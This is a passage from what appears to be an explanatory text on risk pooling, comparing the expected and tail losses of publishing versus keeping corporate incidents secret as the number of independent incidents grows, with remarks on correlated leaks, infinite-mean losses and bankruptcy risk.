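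But if 100 companies with the same exponential curve split 100 incidents equally, each finds its share as bad as a sure loss of 2.59 million. An insurer with many shareholders can therefore be nearly risk-neutral about each policy even if every shareholder is cautious.

The tail order ranks Publish first however many incidents there are, because the worst possible average loss is 10 million for Publish and 40 million for Secret. But with 10,000 independent incidents, secrecy would cost more than the mean loss from publishing only if almost 14% of them leaked, which is practically impossible when each has a 4% chance of leaking.

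Convergence also requires the incidents to be largely independent. If one whistleblower knew about all of them, ES at the 95% level would stay at 32.2 million per incident. Uncertainty about the leak rate has a milder effect. If the rate for every incident is either 2% or 10%, with the same weights as before, the average loss converges to one of the two means, and ES per incident approaches the higher mean, 4.90 million. When losses have an infinite mean, as in the earlier Pareto examples, the average does not converge to a finite value, and pooling can make every participant worse off.

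A company that faces incidents one after another may go bankrupt before it benefits from pooling. With 30 million in the bank, it cannot survive a single leak. If it keeps ten independent incidents secret over the years and never has more than that amount when one occurs, it has a 34% chance of going bankrupt. An insurer with enough capital can survive the early leaks and continue until its average loss per incident is close to the expected loss.
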